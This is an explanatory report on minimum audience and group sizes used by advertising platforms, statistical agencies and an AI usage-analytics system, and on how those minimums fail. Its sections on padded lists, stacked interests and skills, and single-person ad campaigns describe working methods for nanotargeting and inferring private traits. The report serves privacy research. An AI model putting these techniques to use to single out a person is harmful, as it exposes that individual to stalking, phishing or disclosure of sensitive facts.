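# Minimum group sizes as a safeguard against individual targeting by AI, and how they fail

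## What a minimum group size is meant to prevent

A minimum group size is the smallest number of people a group must contain before a system will report on it or deliver messages to it. It is meant to stop anyone from using a tool built for groups to single out one person. Statistical agencies apply minimums when they publish tables about small places, advertising platforms when an advertiser chooses who sees an ad, and some AI companies when they study how people use their products. The minimum can be as low as three or as high as a thousand.

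### Disclosure and reach

Singling someone out can do harm through disclosure, which is learning a fact about one person, or through reach, which is delivering a message to one person.

In a survey of privacy engineering for the EU's network security agency, Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) further divide disclosure into two kinds. Identity disclosure occurs when someone links a record to the person it describes. Attribute disclosure occurs when released data let someone determine a person's confidential value more accurately than before. Either can happen without the other. An observer who learns that everyone in a building earns the minimum wage knows each person's wage without having found anyone's record. An observer can also find someone's record in a file that holds nothing confidential.

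A sender can reach a single person without any information about that person leaking. *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII* (Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2023) describes how a sender might use an advertisement to lure a particular person to a fake login page, or show that person tailored messages for weeks. It also cites a case in which celebrities saw advertisements for a brand before the brand approached them about a collaboration. People know that a direct message is addressed to them, but they usually assume that many others are seeing the same advertisement because nothing indicates otherwise.

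A rule against one of these harms may not prevent the other. In 2018 Facebook required an uploaded list to include at least 20 people before it would deliver advertisements to them. Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018), in *Facebook's Advertising Platform*, found that Audience Insights, a dashboard describing the people in an audience, still worked on a list of one. With the consent of the people they tested, they could use an email address or phone number to recover details such as income, home value and relationship status. Facebook restricted the dashboard to audiences of at least 20 and paid them a $2,000 reward. They also showed that an advertiser could get around the delivery minimum and show an advertisement to one chosen person. When they reported this, Facebook replied that it was "working as designed".

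LinkedIn hid the size of any audience under 300, and its guidelines told advertisers that a campaign needed at least 300 members, but it did not effectively enforce that minimum when delivering advertisements. Merino and colleagues, using three of themselves as targets, ran advertisements that each reached only one person. LinkedIn closed their report in 2023 on the grounds that it did not describe a vulnerability. In November of that year, the researchers noticed that the method had stopped working.

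### Individual targeting by AI

Individual targeting by AI means selecting a particular person, inferring things about them, or writing a message for them. One product may do all three, but a minimum group size affects each one differently.

Selection is the most familiar risk that a minimum group size is meant to prevent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats a person as identified once someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, give the example of an advertising company that recognises visitors across several websites by their device settings, builds a profile of each, and decides which advertisements each should see. The company has identified these visitors even though it never receives their names or email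 addresses.

*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple machine-learning models can infer sensitive traits from people's Reddit comments, and suggests that large language models may do it better. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examines how language models write persuasive text for chosen demographic groups, first from demographic traits alone and then with themes and regional detail added. Its prompts describe groups, but a description of one person would presumably work as well.

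A minimum group size is most effective against selection, because selection picks a person out of a group that can be counted. It limits inference only when the inference is drawn from group figures. When a model guesses someone's health or politics from that person's own comments, there is no group to count. A minimum audience size also doesn't limit what a model writes to each member of the audience.

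### Where a minimum can sit

An advertising platform can apply a minimum group size in at least three places. When an advertiser uploads a list of email addresses, which the platform links to accounts, the platform can require the list to be at least a certain size. The advertiser then adds filters, such as a town or an age range, and the platform can apply a minimum to the people who remain. It can also apply one to the figures it reports back, as LinkedIn did when it hid audience sizes below 300. These checks are separate, so a list of 500 addresses can pass the first and then be filtered down to one person, which only a check on the final audience will catch.

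Statistical agencies and hospitals apply a minimum group size to the tables they publish. Each cell describes a group, such as women in their forties with asthma in one district, and the publisher withholds or merges cells that describe too few people.

AI companies have a newer use for minimum group sizes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn what people use its Claude models for without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and analysts see only descriptions of the clusters. The system discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of conversations or of separate accounts. The account minimum matters because one heavy user could otherwise fill a cluster alone.

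The minimum is one of Clio's four privacy layers. The others are an instruction to leave private details out of conversation summaries, the same instruction for cluster summaries, and a final check in which a model removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text, so they tested the results instead, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no clusters with private data. Their definition of private information is also wider than usual. It covers details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, and groups of those sizes would meet many of the minimums used elsewhere.

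### Identifiers, quasi-identifiers and queries

An identifier is an attribute that points unambiguously to one person, such as a passport number or an email address. Deleting identifiers from a file gives only limited protection, because a combination of ordinary attributes can also single someone out. The EDPB gives the example of a street on live CCTV where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the combination picks out that person as well as a name would.

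Attributes like these, which do not name a person but help to identify one when combined with others, are called quasi-identifiers. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that gender, date of birth and five-digit postcode together are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Whether an attribute is a quasi-identifier depends on what outsiders already know or can look up, so the data holder cannot tell from the data alone.

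A query is a request to a database for a figure computed from its records, such as a count or an average. Under the simplest minimum for queries, the system refuses to answer if the query covers too few people.

### The one-in-k guess

Suppose k people look the same to an observer because they share a postcode, age band and gender. The observer knows that the target is one of them but cannot tell which record is the target's, so a guess has a 1/k chance of being right. A published table has k-anonymity when every record in it has this protection.

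Custodians of health data often set a minimum group size by first deciding what chance of re-identification they will tolerate. *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, which covers Canadian hospital records, finds considerable precedent for a probability of 0.2, or groups of five, mostly where the data go to a trusted researcher or someone who has signed an agreement. Some custodians accept 0.33, or groups of three, under quite restrictive conditions. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* uses 0.09, or groups of roughly eleven, for a pharmaceutical company's scientific publications, because a reader might have other public information about the patients.

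Little theory supports such numbers. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), a paper for a review by the UK's National Statistician, discusses the rules that data laboratories apply to researchers' results before release, including the threshold rule. It calls these rules arbitrary heuristics, justified only by an appeal to the test of time, and considers a formal evaluation overdue.

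The 1/k limit applies to the chance of identifying which record belongs to the target, but most observers want to learn a fact in that record. If m of the k people have some trait, an observer who knows only that the target is in the group should put the target's chance of having it at m/k. That can be anything from zero to one, whatever the value of k.

In a hypothetical case, an employer has ten staff in two offices and a database that answers questions only about groups of at least five. The sensitive fact is whether someone uses the company's debt-advice service.

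| Name | Office | Age | Uses debt advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Leeds | 29 | No |
| Beth | Leeds | 34 | Yes |
| Carl | Leeds | 41 | No |
| Dina | Leeds | 52 | Yes |
| Ewan | Leeds | 58 | No |
| Fay | York | 27 | Yes |
| Gus | York | 33 | Yes |
| Hana | York | 45 | Yes |
| Ivor | York | 51 | Yes |
| Joan | York | 60 | Yes |

The names are identifiers, and office and age are quasi-identifiers. A manager who cannot see the table asks how many York staff over 50 use the service. The question covers only Ivor and Joan, so the system refuses, which is what the minimum is for. The manager then asks about the Leeds office and learns that two of its five staff use the service. This is fairly harmless because, as far as the manager can tell, Beth and Amir are each 40% likely to be users.

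Next the manager asks about York. This question also covers five people, so the system answers that all five use the service. The manager now knows that Joan and everyone else in her office use it. The manager still has only a one-in-five chance of guessing which record is Joan's, but no longer needs to find it.

Some rules for published tables apply the minimum to the figure in the cell rather than to the number of people the question covered. Such a rule would have made matters worse here. The system would withhold the harmless Leeds answer, because two is less than five, and release the York one.

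### What the guess takes for granted

The York answer was harmful because the one-in-k guess holds only if the members of a group differ in the sensitive fact. Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimated how often that condition would fail by chance. If a trait has three equally common values, the chance that five people all share one is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. A file of 60,000 people divided into groups of five would then contain about 148 uniform groups, exposing about 740 people.

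By the same formula, the chance for a group of ten is 1 in 19,683. This supports a larger minimum less than it seems to, because the formula assumes that the trait is unrelated to what defines the group, and people often share an office or a clinic for reasons connected with the trait. If everyone in York had just taken a large pay cut, an office of fifty might give the same answer as an office of five.

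The members don't have to be identical, either. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a line manager sees only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody scored the company culture above 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of it. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer make a similar point about salaries. When everyone in the group earns about the same, an observer gets a good estimate of the target's pay without knowing which record is theirs.

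The one-in-k guess also assumes that the observer knows nothing else. Members of a group often know more about it than anyone else does. Beth knows that she is one of the two Leeds users, so she puts the chance for each of her four colleagues at 25%, while the manager would put it at 40%. If Dina tells Beth that she is the other user, Beth also knows that Amir, Carl and Ewan do not use the service. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a formal treatment of anonymity in files of individual records, describes both weaknesses, the shared value and the background knowledge, as attacks that k-anonymity remains vulnerable to.

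Finally, the guess depends on the observer seeing the group only once. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes what happens when the same person appears in several releases, each protected separately. The person's true value must be possible under every release, so the observer can rule out any value that isn't common to all of them. If one hospital's table narrows a patient's condition to asthma, diabetes or epilepsy, and another's narrows it to diabetes, gout or migraine, the patient has diabetes, even though both hospitals respected their minimums. This is one reason the EDPB does not treat group figures as anonymous merely because they describe groups. The figures may relate to a person if someone could use a technique to extract information about that person from them.

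### What to ask of any minimum

A rule that requires only "at least 50 people" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who is counted. The 50 might be entries on an uploaded list, accounts that the platform has matched to those entries, or people who can actually receive the message, and these totals can differ widely.

The timing of the count also matters. A platform can count when the advertiser uploads the list, after the last filter, or at delivery, and the audience may shrink at each step.

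The hardest part of defining a minimum is deciding which combinations it covers. If it applies to each attribute separately, it will miss the person in the black suit with the dog, since suits and dogs are each common. If it applies to each query separately, it will miss a series of permitted questions that together isolate someone. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe a stricter rule for databases, under which the system refuses a query if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would isolate too few people. The system must then track every earlier query, which takes a lot of computation, and two users can still get around the rule by asking different questions and pooling their answers.

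## How advertising platforms set and count the minimum

Google will deliver advertisements to a list with as few as 100 recently active people. OpenAI requires 25,000 matched users, meaning accounts it has linked to entries on the list, before an advertiser can direct ChatGPT advertisements at them. The two companies also count different people, and platforms count at different points between when an advertiser uploads a list and when the platform delivers an advertisement.

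### From uploaded list to delivered advertisement

A custom audience is one that a platform builds from a list of identifiers an advertiser uploads. On Facebook, the list could contain names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and mobile identifiers, according to *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). ChatGPT advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers and the advertising identifier that Google assigns to Android phones, according to OpenAI's help page *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*.

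The advertiser can hash the list before uploading it, which turns each email address into a string of fixed length. There is no practical way to reverse this, although anyone can hash a guessed address and check whether the strings match. The same address always gives the same string, so a platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. OpenAI requires advertisers to put addresses in lower case and remove stray spaces before hashing, since one different character would produce a different string.

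Microsoft's *Market to segments on LinkedIn with LinkedIn Matched Audiences* presents hashing as a protection because LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, can match the hashed addresses but cannot decode them. Hashing mostly protects people who have no LinkedIn account. It does not prevent individual targeting, because a hashed list of one address still matches one member. OpenAI also accepts unhashed addresses. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it then hashes them itself, but a spokesperson said that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

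Next the platform tries to match each entry to an account. OpenAI leaves out invalid values, duplicates and identifiers it cannot match. LinkedIn does not match members who have opted out of sharing their data with outside applications. When Faizullabhoy and Korolova tested Twitter in 2018, it excluded accounts it considered spam. A count of users should also treat a customer's email address and phone number as one person. OpenAI lets advertisers mix the two in one file, but its help page mentions only duplicate values, not different identifiers for the same customer.

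Most platforms that accept lists apply their minimum at this point. OpenAI marks lists with fewer than 25,000 matched users "Exclusion only", which means the advertiser can use them to exclude people from seeing an advertisement but not to target them. TikTok's *About Custom Audiences* sets the minimum at 1,000 matched users. TikTok's *How to create a Custom Audience with a customer file* also requires at least 1,000 entries in the file, which any list with 1,000 matches already has. For lists used on its search, display and YouTube networks, Google's *About your data segment compatibility* requires at least 100 people active in the last 30 days.

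The advertiser can then narrow the audience by place, age or other attributes, or remove the people on a second list. OpenAI recounts the audience after such exclusions. Its help page doesn't state whether it also recounts when an advertiser limits a campaign to certain US postcodes, an option that the marketing news site PPC Land dates to May 2026.

Apple, which sells advertisements in its App Store and news app, delivers a personalised advertisement only if more than 5,000 people meet all of the advertiser's criteria. If too few do, according to Apple's *Modify audience settings*, it puts the advertisements on hold until the audience grows. The Trade Desk, which buys advertising space across many websites and apps for advertisers, has a similar rule. Feathr's *Microtargeting Policy Update FAQ*, for customers whose campaigns it runs through The Trade Desk, says each ad group (a set of advertisements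 with the same targeting) must have more than 1,500 active IDs left after every filter.

Google also has a rule about the final audience. *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* forbids advertisers from combining a list with other criteria, such as location, to target "a relatively small number of users", but it doesn't specify a minimum number.

People in the audience are eligible to see the advertisement, but advertisers still compete for the space. OpenAI lets an advertiser multiply its maximum bid by anything from 0.1 to 10 when the viewer is on a chosen list. A high multiplier could direct much of a budget towards a few people without changing who is eligible, which may be why OpenAI also applies the 25,000 minimum to bid adjustments. The advertisements ChatGPT shows also depend on the conversation, so an advertisement with 25,000 eligible viewers may reach only a few of them,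 although the advertiser would not have chosen which ones.

Finally, the platform applies a minimum when it reports audience sizes, which limits what advertisers can see rather than whom they can reach. Merino and colleagues found that Facebook and TikTok would not show the exact size of an audience below 1,000, and LinkedIn would not below 300. Facebook had raised its figure from 20 to 1,000 in 2018, but advertisers could still advertise to smaller audiences. *What is the minimum audience upload limit?*, a 2026 help page from the advertising software company Metadata, notes that Facebook displays a list of 500 as "less than 1,000" but still lets the advertiser use it.

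Hiding small numbers did not always prevent disclosure. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reports that Facebook stopped showing any reach estimates for campaigns using uploaded lists because researchers had shown that the estimates could reveal individuals' attributes. Facebook later fixed the flaw and restored the estimates. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook is reinstating reach estimates in custom audiences*, a Facebook spokesperson said advertisers had kept asking for them.

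### The current minimums

The table gives the minimum for delivering advertisements to a chosen audience. The 2018 figures are from Faizullabhoy and Korolova and apply to uploaded lists.

| Platform | 2018 | Current | Who counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | – | 25,000 | Matched users on the list, and those left after exclusions | OpenAI; July 2026, with an exemption for exclusion lists since about 31 August |
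| Apple | – | More than 5,000 | People who meet all the criteria | Apple; May 2026 |
| The Trade Desk | – | More than 1,500 | Active IDs left after all filters | Feathr; July 2026 |
| TikTok | – | 1,000 | Matched users on the list | TikTok; November 2025 |
| LinkedIn | 300 | 300 | Matched members on the list | Microsoft; the Metadata page gave the same figure in March 2026 |
| Google | 1,000 | 100 | People on the list active in the last 30 days | Google; December 2025 |
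| Meta (Facebook) | 20 | 100 | People on the list | *What is the minimum audience upload limit?*; March 2026 |

The Meta figure comes from companies whose software sends lists to Facebook. They do not make clear whether Meta counts entries or matches, but they show roughly when the minimum changed. *Why am I getting an error message* (Sigler, 2021), a post on the user forum of the marketing company Klaviyo, put the Facebook minimum at 20 people. In April 2023, a Klaviyo employee added that it was now 100.

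Faizullabhoy and Korolova also found that Twitter had a minimum of 500 and that, of the four platforms they surveyed, only Google had policies prohibiting the targeting of individuals. Google has since lowered its minimum the most.

The LinkedIn row makes the protection look more stable than it was. When Merino and colleagues reached single members in 2023, they described each target by location and professional skills instead of uploading a list, so the 300-match rule for lists did not apply. A platform can enforce its rule for lists and still let advertisers target individuals by other means.

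### Entries, accounts and active people

Suppose a bookshop uploads 3,000 entries. After the platform removes duplicates and mistyped addresses, 2,700 remain, and 1,400 of them match accounts. Of those account holders, 900 have been active in the past month. The shop then limits the campaign to women over 60 in one town, which leaves 40 people.

The bookshop's list of 1,400 would meet TikTok's minimum of 1,000. It would also meet Google's minimum of 100 active users, although narrowing the audience to 40 might break Google's ban on very narrow targeting. OpenAI would reject a list of 1,400 for targeting. A rule like Apple's, which counts the people who meet every criterion, would stop the campaign because only 40 people do. Raising a minimum from 1,000 to 1,300 matched users would not stop the campaign, but even a minimum of 50 would if it applied to the final audience.

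It is easy to confuse the number of entries in an uploaded list with the number of users they match. Cox wrote that a list for ChatGPT must have more than 25,000 entries, but the OpenAI spokesperson quoted in the same article referred to matched users. If 40% of entries match, an advertiser needs a list of 62,500 to reach 25,000 matched users. PPC Land made a different mistake when it explained Google's new rule. In its example, an advertiser who uploads 150 addresses and gets 75 matches supposedly still meets the minimum of 100.

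The Trade Desk counts active IDs rather than people. Its *Glossary* defines these as the identifiers in a data segment that the company has seen in bidding within the last seven days, including browser cookies and device numbers. Someone with a phone, a laptop and a tablet could account for three, so 1,500 IDs might be only 500 people. The count can also be too low, because many of the people an advertiser knows about will not have been online where The Trade Desk could see them that week. Feathr tells customers to start with at least 2,000 people to clear 1,500 IDs, which suggests that it worries more about missing people than about counting them repeatedly.

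Counting only recent activity excludes dormant accounts, which makes it harder to pad a group by filling it up to the minimum with accounts that will not receive the message. But it also makes the total unstable. According to PPC Land, a Google audience can qualify one week and fall below 100 the next, which pauses the campaign.

Apple excludes people who have turned off personalised advertisements from any audience filtered by age or gender, but it doesn't explain on its help page whether it does this before or after counting to its minimum of 5,000. Apple reports that 78% of App Store searches on recent versions of its phone software come from devices with the setting off. If it excludes people after counting, and if the share of people with the setting off is also 78%, an audience of 5,000 would contain about 1,100 people who could see the advertisement.

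### OpenAI's 25,000 rule

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and opened its self-service tool to all US businesses on 5 May. PPC Land reports that an entrepreneur, Juozas Kaziukenas, posted screenshots of custom audiences on 14 May, when only some advertisers had access to them. OpenAI first publicly described the rules in July.

In the July version of its help page, OpenAI required every custom audience to have at least 25,000 matched users "before it can be used". The minimum applied to lists for reaching people, excluding them and adjusting bids, and OpenAI marked smaller lists "Too small". It recommended at least 100,000 users but did not explain either number.

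Under that version, a business with a few thousand recent customers could not stop paying to advertise to them. OpenAI removed this restriction in the week of 31 August, when it emailed advertisers that they could use smaller lists for exclusions. PPC Land (2026) saw the change as consistent with the original purpose, because including a small list concentrates an advertisement on a few identifiable people, while excluding one keeps it away from them. That is true of a single exclusion from a broad audience, but subtracting one list from another can still leave very few people. OpenAI's count after exclusions, which was already in the July rules, therefore matters more now that advertisers can subtract small lists.

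The same update let advertisers add and remove members without creating a new list. Previously, a list's membership stayed the same after OpenAI first counted it. Now that lists can change, a minimum has to apply for as long as the list is in use, because a count made at upload soon goes out of date.

### Google's reduction to 100

Before Google lowered its minimums, search campaigns required audiences of at least 1,000, while its display network, which places advertisements on other companies' websites, already accepted audiences of 100. According to Adegbola's *Google lowers audience size limits across Ads*, Google lowered the minimum for customer lists in search campaigns to 100 in May and later extended that minimum to every network and type of audience.

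MediaPost's *How Google Lowering Ad Audience Size Limits Can Improve Performance* dates the completed change to December 2025. PPC Land gives December 2024, but its article also discusses Google products from February and April 2025, so December 2025 is almost certainly right.

Google has lowered its minimum for customer lists from 1,000 matched users to 100 active users, though the old minimum still applies to lists uploaded before February 2024 and not refreshed since. A list with 1,000 matches might have had only a few hundred active users, so the reduction may be less than tenfold in practice. Google also lowered the minimum for its Audience Insights feature from 1,000 to 100, which loosened the limit on disclosing information about small groups as well as the limit on reaching them with ads.

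Google made no formal announcement, and the reasons given in the trade press are commercial. Adegbola and MediaPost both emphasise small businesses, which often could not assemble 1,000 eligible people. A marketer quoted by MediaPost said that many practitioners had "lost faith in remarketing", meaning advertising to people who have already dealt with a business, because their lists were too small to use. PPC Land suggests that Google may also have been responding to competition from Meta and Amazon, and to advertisers' greater dependence on their own customer lists now that browsers and privacy laws have made it harder to track people across websites. It adds that Google's automated bidding may have become good enough to work with less data. Adegbola mentions privacy only to ask whether safeguards would develop alongside the wider access.

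PPC Land reports that Google requires an advertiser to have a good compliance record, 90 days' history and more than $50,000 in lifetime spending before it can target people on a customer list. Those conditions probably deter a stalker with a new account more than a minimum of 100 does, though they do little to stop an established company that wants to reach one person.

### Why the numbers differ by a factor of 250

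Platform size does not explain the gap between 100 and 25,000. LinkedIn had about a billion members when Merino and colleagues studied it, and Cox reports that ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, yet OpenAI's minimum is 83 times LinkedIn's. Platforms also differ in which users they count, which explains some of the variation, but a list of 25,000 matched users would have to be extraordinarily inactive to contain only 100 active ones.

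A platform can also have both privacy and commercial reasons for the same minimum. Apple's page for advertisers gives privacy as the reason, asserting that a segment of at least 5,000 people "ensures that no customer can be individually targeted". Feathr defends The Trade Desk's higher minimum mainly on business grounds, saying that small audiences are harder to deliver ads to, produce less meaningful statistics and tie up budgets. Microsoft recommends 10,000 contacts for a LinkedIn list, even though 300 is enough. OpenAI's recommendation of 100,000 suggests that it, too, thinks larger lists perform better, so its minimum of 25,000 could reflect caution about privacy, a judgment about ad performance, or both.

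The one-in-k chance of a correct guess cannot determine the right minimum for an uploaded list, because the advertiser already knows who is on it. A larger minimum makes it harder to reach one person by padding the list with accounts that will not see the advertisement. A minimum of 100 requires 99 such accounts and a minimum of 25,000 requires 24,999, provided that the platform counts them. When Facebook asked Faizullabhoy and Korolova how to fix its minimum of 20, they recommended raising it to between 500 and 1,000 and being stricter about which accounts count towards it.

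## Reaching one person with padded lists and combined attributes

Faizullabhoy and Korolova met Facebook's minimum of 20 by padding their list with 19 accounts that would never see their advertisement, so they wanted Facebook to count more strictly. Other researchers reached single people without uploading a list, by describing the target in so much detail that nobody else matched. This worked because Facebook and LinkedIn did not enforce a minimum on audiences built that way.

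### Padding a list

Faizullabhoy and Korolova put their target on a list padded with 19 Facebook users who had installed an ad-blocking browser extension. Facebook counted 20 people and ran the campaign, but only the target could see the advertisement. The other 19 users added almost nothing to the cost, because the researchers paid per click and those users couldn't click on an advertisement they never saw.

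The researchers used the same ad-blocking accounts in many lists that differed by only one person, and Facebook never flagged them. An advertiser therefore has to assemble the padding only once and can then reach any number of people one at a time. Raising the minimum from 20 to 1,000 makes it about 50 times as much work to reach the first person, but adds very little to the work of reaching each person after that.

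The padding may not have needed to come from real accounts. *Surveillance*, a doctoral dissertation (Vines, 2017), reports a preliminary test in which padding a list with 19 invented email addresses, none connected to a Facebook account, was enough to target a test user. This suggests that Facebook was then counting entries on the list instead of matched users.

Twitter's exclusion of spam accounts would remove the fake accounts it detected, but people who block ads are real users and would pass a spam check.

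An advertiser could also pad a list with ordinary users and then filter them out. Merino and colleagues recount a Hawkers co-founder's description of how the brand reached the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo on Twitter, the celebrity case mentioned earlier. The company uploaded a list that met the minimum size but had Ronaldo as its only man, then limited the campaign to men. Twitter checked the size of the list but not the residual audience (the people left after all exclusions and filters).

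Each kind of padding gets past some ways of counting and not others.

| Padding | Source | A count that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented email addresses | Vines | Matched users |
| Fake accounts | Faizullabhoy and Korolova | Accounts that pass a spam check |
| Dormant accounts | Faizullabhoy and Korolova | Recently active users |
| Users who block advertisements | Faizullabhoy and Korolova | Users who have recently received an advertisement |
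| Users whom a later filter removes | Merino and colleagues | The residual audience |

Counting recently active users, as Google does, would not necessarily exclude people with ad blockers, who may use the platform every day.

### A reporting tool without the minimum

Facebook's Audience Insights dashboard accepted a list of one person and displayed some of the pages that person had liked. It did not state their income or relationship status outright, but when Faizullabhoy and Korolova applied a filter such as "single" or "lives with housemates", the display disappeared if the person did not match. By applying one filter at a time, the researchers could get a yes or no answer for most of the more than 2,000 categories.

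They tried this on friends, some of whom agreed to unfriend them first, and checked the answers against what the friends told them or what they already knew. The dashboard gave ages to within a year. It could also reveal things that people had hidden from strangers, and things that Facebook had inferred from their behaviour without being told.

Facebook had apparently considered small audiences for a few categories. With filters for sexual orientation and life events, the display disappeared for any small audience, whether or not the person matched. Faizullabhoy and Korolova suspected that different teams had built the advertising tools, which made it hard for anyone to track how the tools interacted.

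Facebook answered the report on the dashboard within four days, but took two months to respond to the report on padded lists and paid nothing for it. It seems to have regarded disclosing information about a person as a security flaw, and reaching that person with an ad as normal use of the product. But the repaired dashboard required only 20 people, a minimum the researchers had already met by padding a list with 19 dummy accounts.

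### Korolova's campaigns and Facebook's first minimum

Advertisers were reaching individuals on Facebook before it let them upload lists. Merino and colleagues recount that in 2009 Dave Kerpen aimed an advertisement at married 31-year-old women in New York who worked for Likeable Media. It reached only his wife, who then reached him the same way.

Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, used such narrow campaigns to learn things people had kept private. One target was a friend who had hidden her birthday from everyone on Facebook. Korolova knew where the friend worked and had gone to college, and knew she was the only person at that workplace from that college. Korolova ran several identical ads for women with that workplace and college, each aimed at a single age from 33 to 37. Facebook delivered only the ad for 35-year-olds, and the friend was 35. This cost a few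 cents, and the friend did not have to click on anything.

Korolova also correctly inferred that a woman she was not connected to was interested in women, which the woman had shared only with her friends. Facebook never gave advertisers anyone's age or orientation, but in both cases this information could be inferred from which advertisement Facebook reported delivering. A minimum group size for delivery can therefore protect private information as well as block individually targeted messages.

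In a second method, an advertiser could show one person an advertisement for marriage counselling, for example, and treat a click as a sign of marital problems. Korolova tested this only with harmless subjects, such as whether someone was hiring.

Korolova reported the problem to Facebook on 13 July 2010, and a week later Facebook introduced its first minimum. When an advertiser created a campaign, Facebook estimated the audience size and suggested a broader audience if the estimate was below about 20 people. Korolova called this a soft threshold and predicted that an advertiser could get past it with about 20 fake accounts that shared the target's known attributes.

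### How each attribute shrinks an audience

Suppose a platform has N users, and an advertiser selects attributes that fractions p₁, p₂, … of them have. If the attributes are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change a person's chance of having another, the expected number of users who have all of them is N × p₁ × p₂ × …

One of the three researchers whom Merino and colleagues targeted on LinkedIn lived in an area with 4.2 million members. This person's median skill appeared on 10.5 million of LinkedIn's 970 million profiles, or about 1.1% of them. If every skill were that common and all were independent, the audience would shrink as follows:

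| Attributes selected | Expected audience |
|---|---|
| Location | 4,200,000 |
| Location and one skill | 45,000 |
| Location and two skills | 490 |
| Location and three skills | 5 |
| Location and four skills | 0.06 |

An audience of 0.06 people is best read as the expected number of people other than the target who match by coincidence, since the target certainly matches. At 0.06, the target has about a 94% chance of being the only match.

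The real campaigns needed many more skills than this. When Merino and colleagues selected seven of this person's skills, LinkedIn displayed the advertisement 63 times, but only three times to the target. With ten skills, it displayed the advertisement 55 times, twice to the target. The estimate would have been far off even with skills much more common than the median one. If 100 million members had listed each of the seven skills, the formula would still give an expected audience of only about 0.5.

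The main problem with the simple formula is that it assumes attributes are independent. Skills often appear together, so a member who lists one programming language is likely to list another, along with data analysis and machine learning. The correct calculation multiplies by the share of the remaining audience that has each new attribute, not by the share of all users who have it. A skill that 1% of members list might be listed by half of the people who already match the other criteria. Adding it would halve the audience, but the simple formula would divide it by 100.

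The formula overestimates the audience when attributes rarely occur together. Korolova's friend was the only person from her college at her workplace, which nobody could have worked out from the size of the college or the workplace. A platform therefore has to count the people who match every attribute, because checking how common each one is doesn't show whether the combination is safe.

### How many interests single out a Facebook user

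González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, directly measured audiences defined by combinations of interests. Facebook assigns its users interests, such as "Italian food", based on their activity on Facebook and other sites, and advertisers can select people by these interests. The researchers had the interests of 2,390 people who had installed their browser extension, which estimated Facebook's advertising revenue from each user. The median participant had 426 interests.

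For each user, the researchers used Facebook's advertising tool to look up how many people shared one of the user's interests. They then added more interests one at a time, up to Facebook's limit of 25, and checked the count after each. The counts covered 1.5 billion users in 50 countries. Audience sizes for each number of interests varied from user to user. If the 90th percentile for some number of interests is 500, that many interests narrow the audience to 500 people or fewer for 90% of users.

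They wanted to know when the audience would fall to one, but at the time Facebook did not report any number below 20. They therefore fitted a curve to the sizes they could see and extended it downwards. With V as the audience size and N as the number of interests, the curve is

log V = B − A × log(N + 1)

where A and B are constants estimated from the data. V reaches one when N = 10^(B/A) − 1. The researchers call this number N_P, the number of interests that make a user unique with probability P.

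| Probability of being unique | Rarest interests needed | Random interests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 27.0 |

The paper summarises the 90% row as four rare interests or 22 random ones. An advertiser could not use 27 random interests, because Facebook allowed only 25.

The model has two weaknesses. It extends the curve into a range where the researchers had no data, and the users in its data were volunteers, at least 1,949 of them men. The researchers therefore tested it with real advertisements in October and November 2020, using three of themselves as targets. They were attempting nanotargeting, which means delivering an advertisement to only one chosen person. For each target they ran seven worldwide campaigns, each with 5 to 22 randomly chosen interests.

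A campaign counted as a success only if Facebook reported reaching one person, the target's click appeared in the researchers' server records, and the target took a screenshot of the advertisement and Facebook's explanation for showing it. Eight of the nine campaigns with 18 or more interests succeeded, as did one of the three with 12, but none with nine or fewer did. The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total, and Facebook charged nothing for three of them.

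The results for one target also show how unevenly audiences shrink. The campaign reached 201 people with 12 interests, 92 with 18, and only the target with 20. These counts include only the people Facebook reached in 33 hours of advertising, so the full audiences may have been larger.

Facebook flagged only one of the 21 audiences as too narrow while the researchers were setting up the campaigns. After they replaced one interest, the warning disappeared and the campaign reached only its target. González-Cabañas and colleagues concluded that Facebook no longer applied the limit it had introduced after Korolova's study. The limit may never have been firm, since Korolova described it as a suggestion to the advertiser. Facebook closed the researchers' advertising account a few days after the experiment without giving a reason. The researchers had also used the account to send many queries for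 other research, so they could not tell whether the campaigns were the cause.

### The same method with public profiles

A stranger would find it hard to learn 18 interests that Facebook has assigned to someone, but any LinkedIn member could look up another member's location and skills. Merino and colleagues collected 3,352 profiles that listed skills and applied a similar model. They estimated that a location and 13 random skills make a member unique with 75% probability, and that 21 skills raise this to 90%. Five skills are enough for 75% if they are the member's rarest.

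These results also suggest that skills are far from independent. The median location in the sample had about a million members, and adding eight random skills to a member's location gave a 50% chance that the member was unique. To narrow a million people to one, each of the eight skills has to divide the audience by between five and six on average. If skills were independent, a skill listed by ten million members would divide it by 97.

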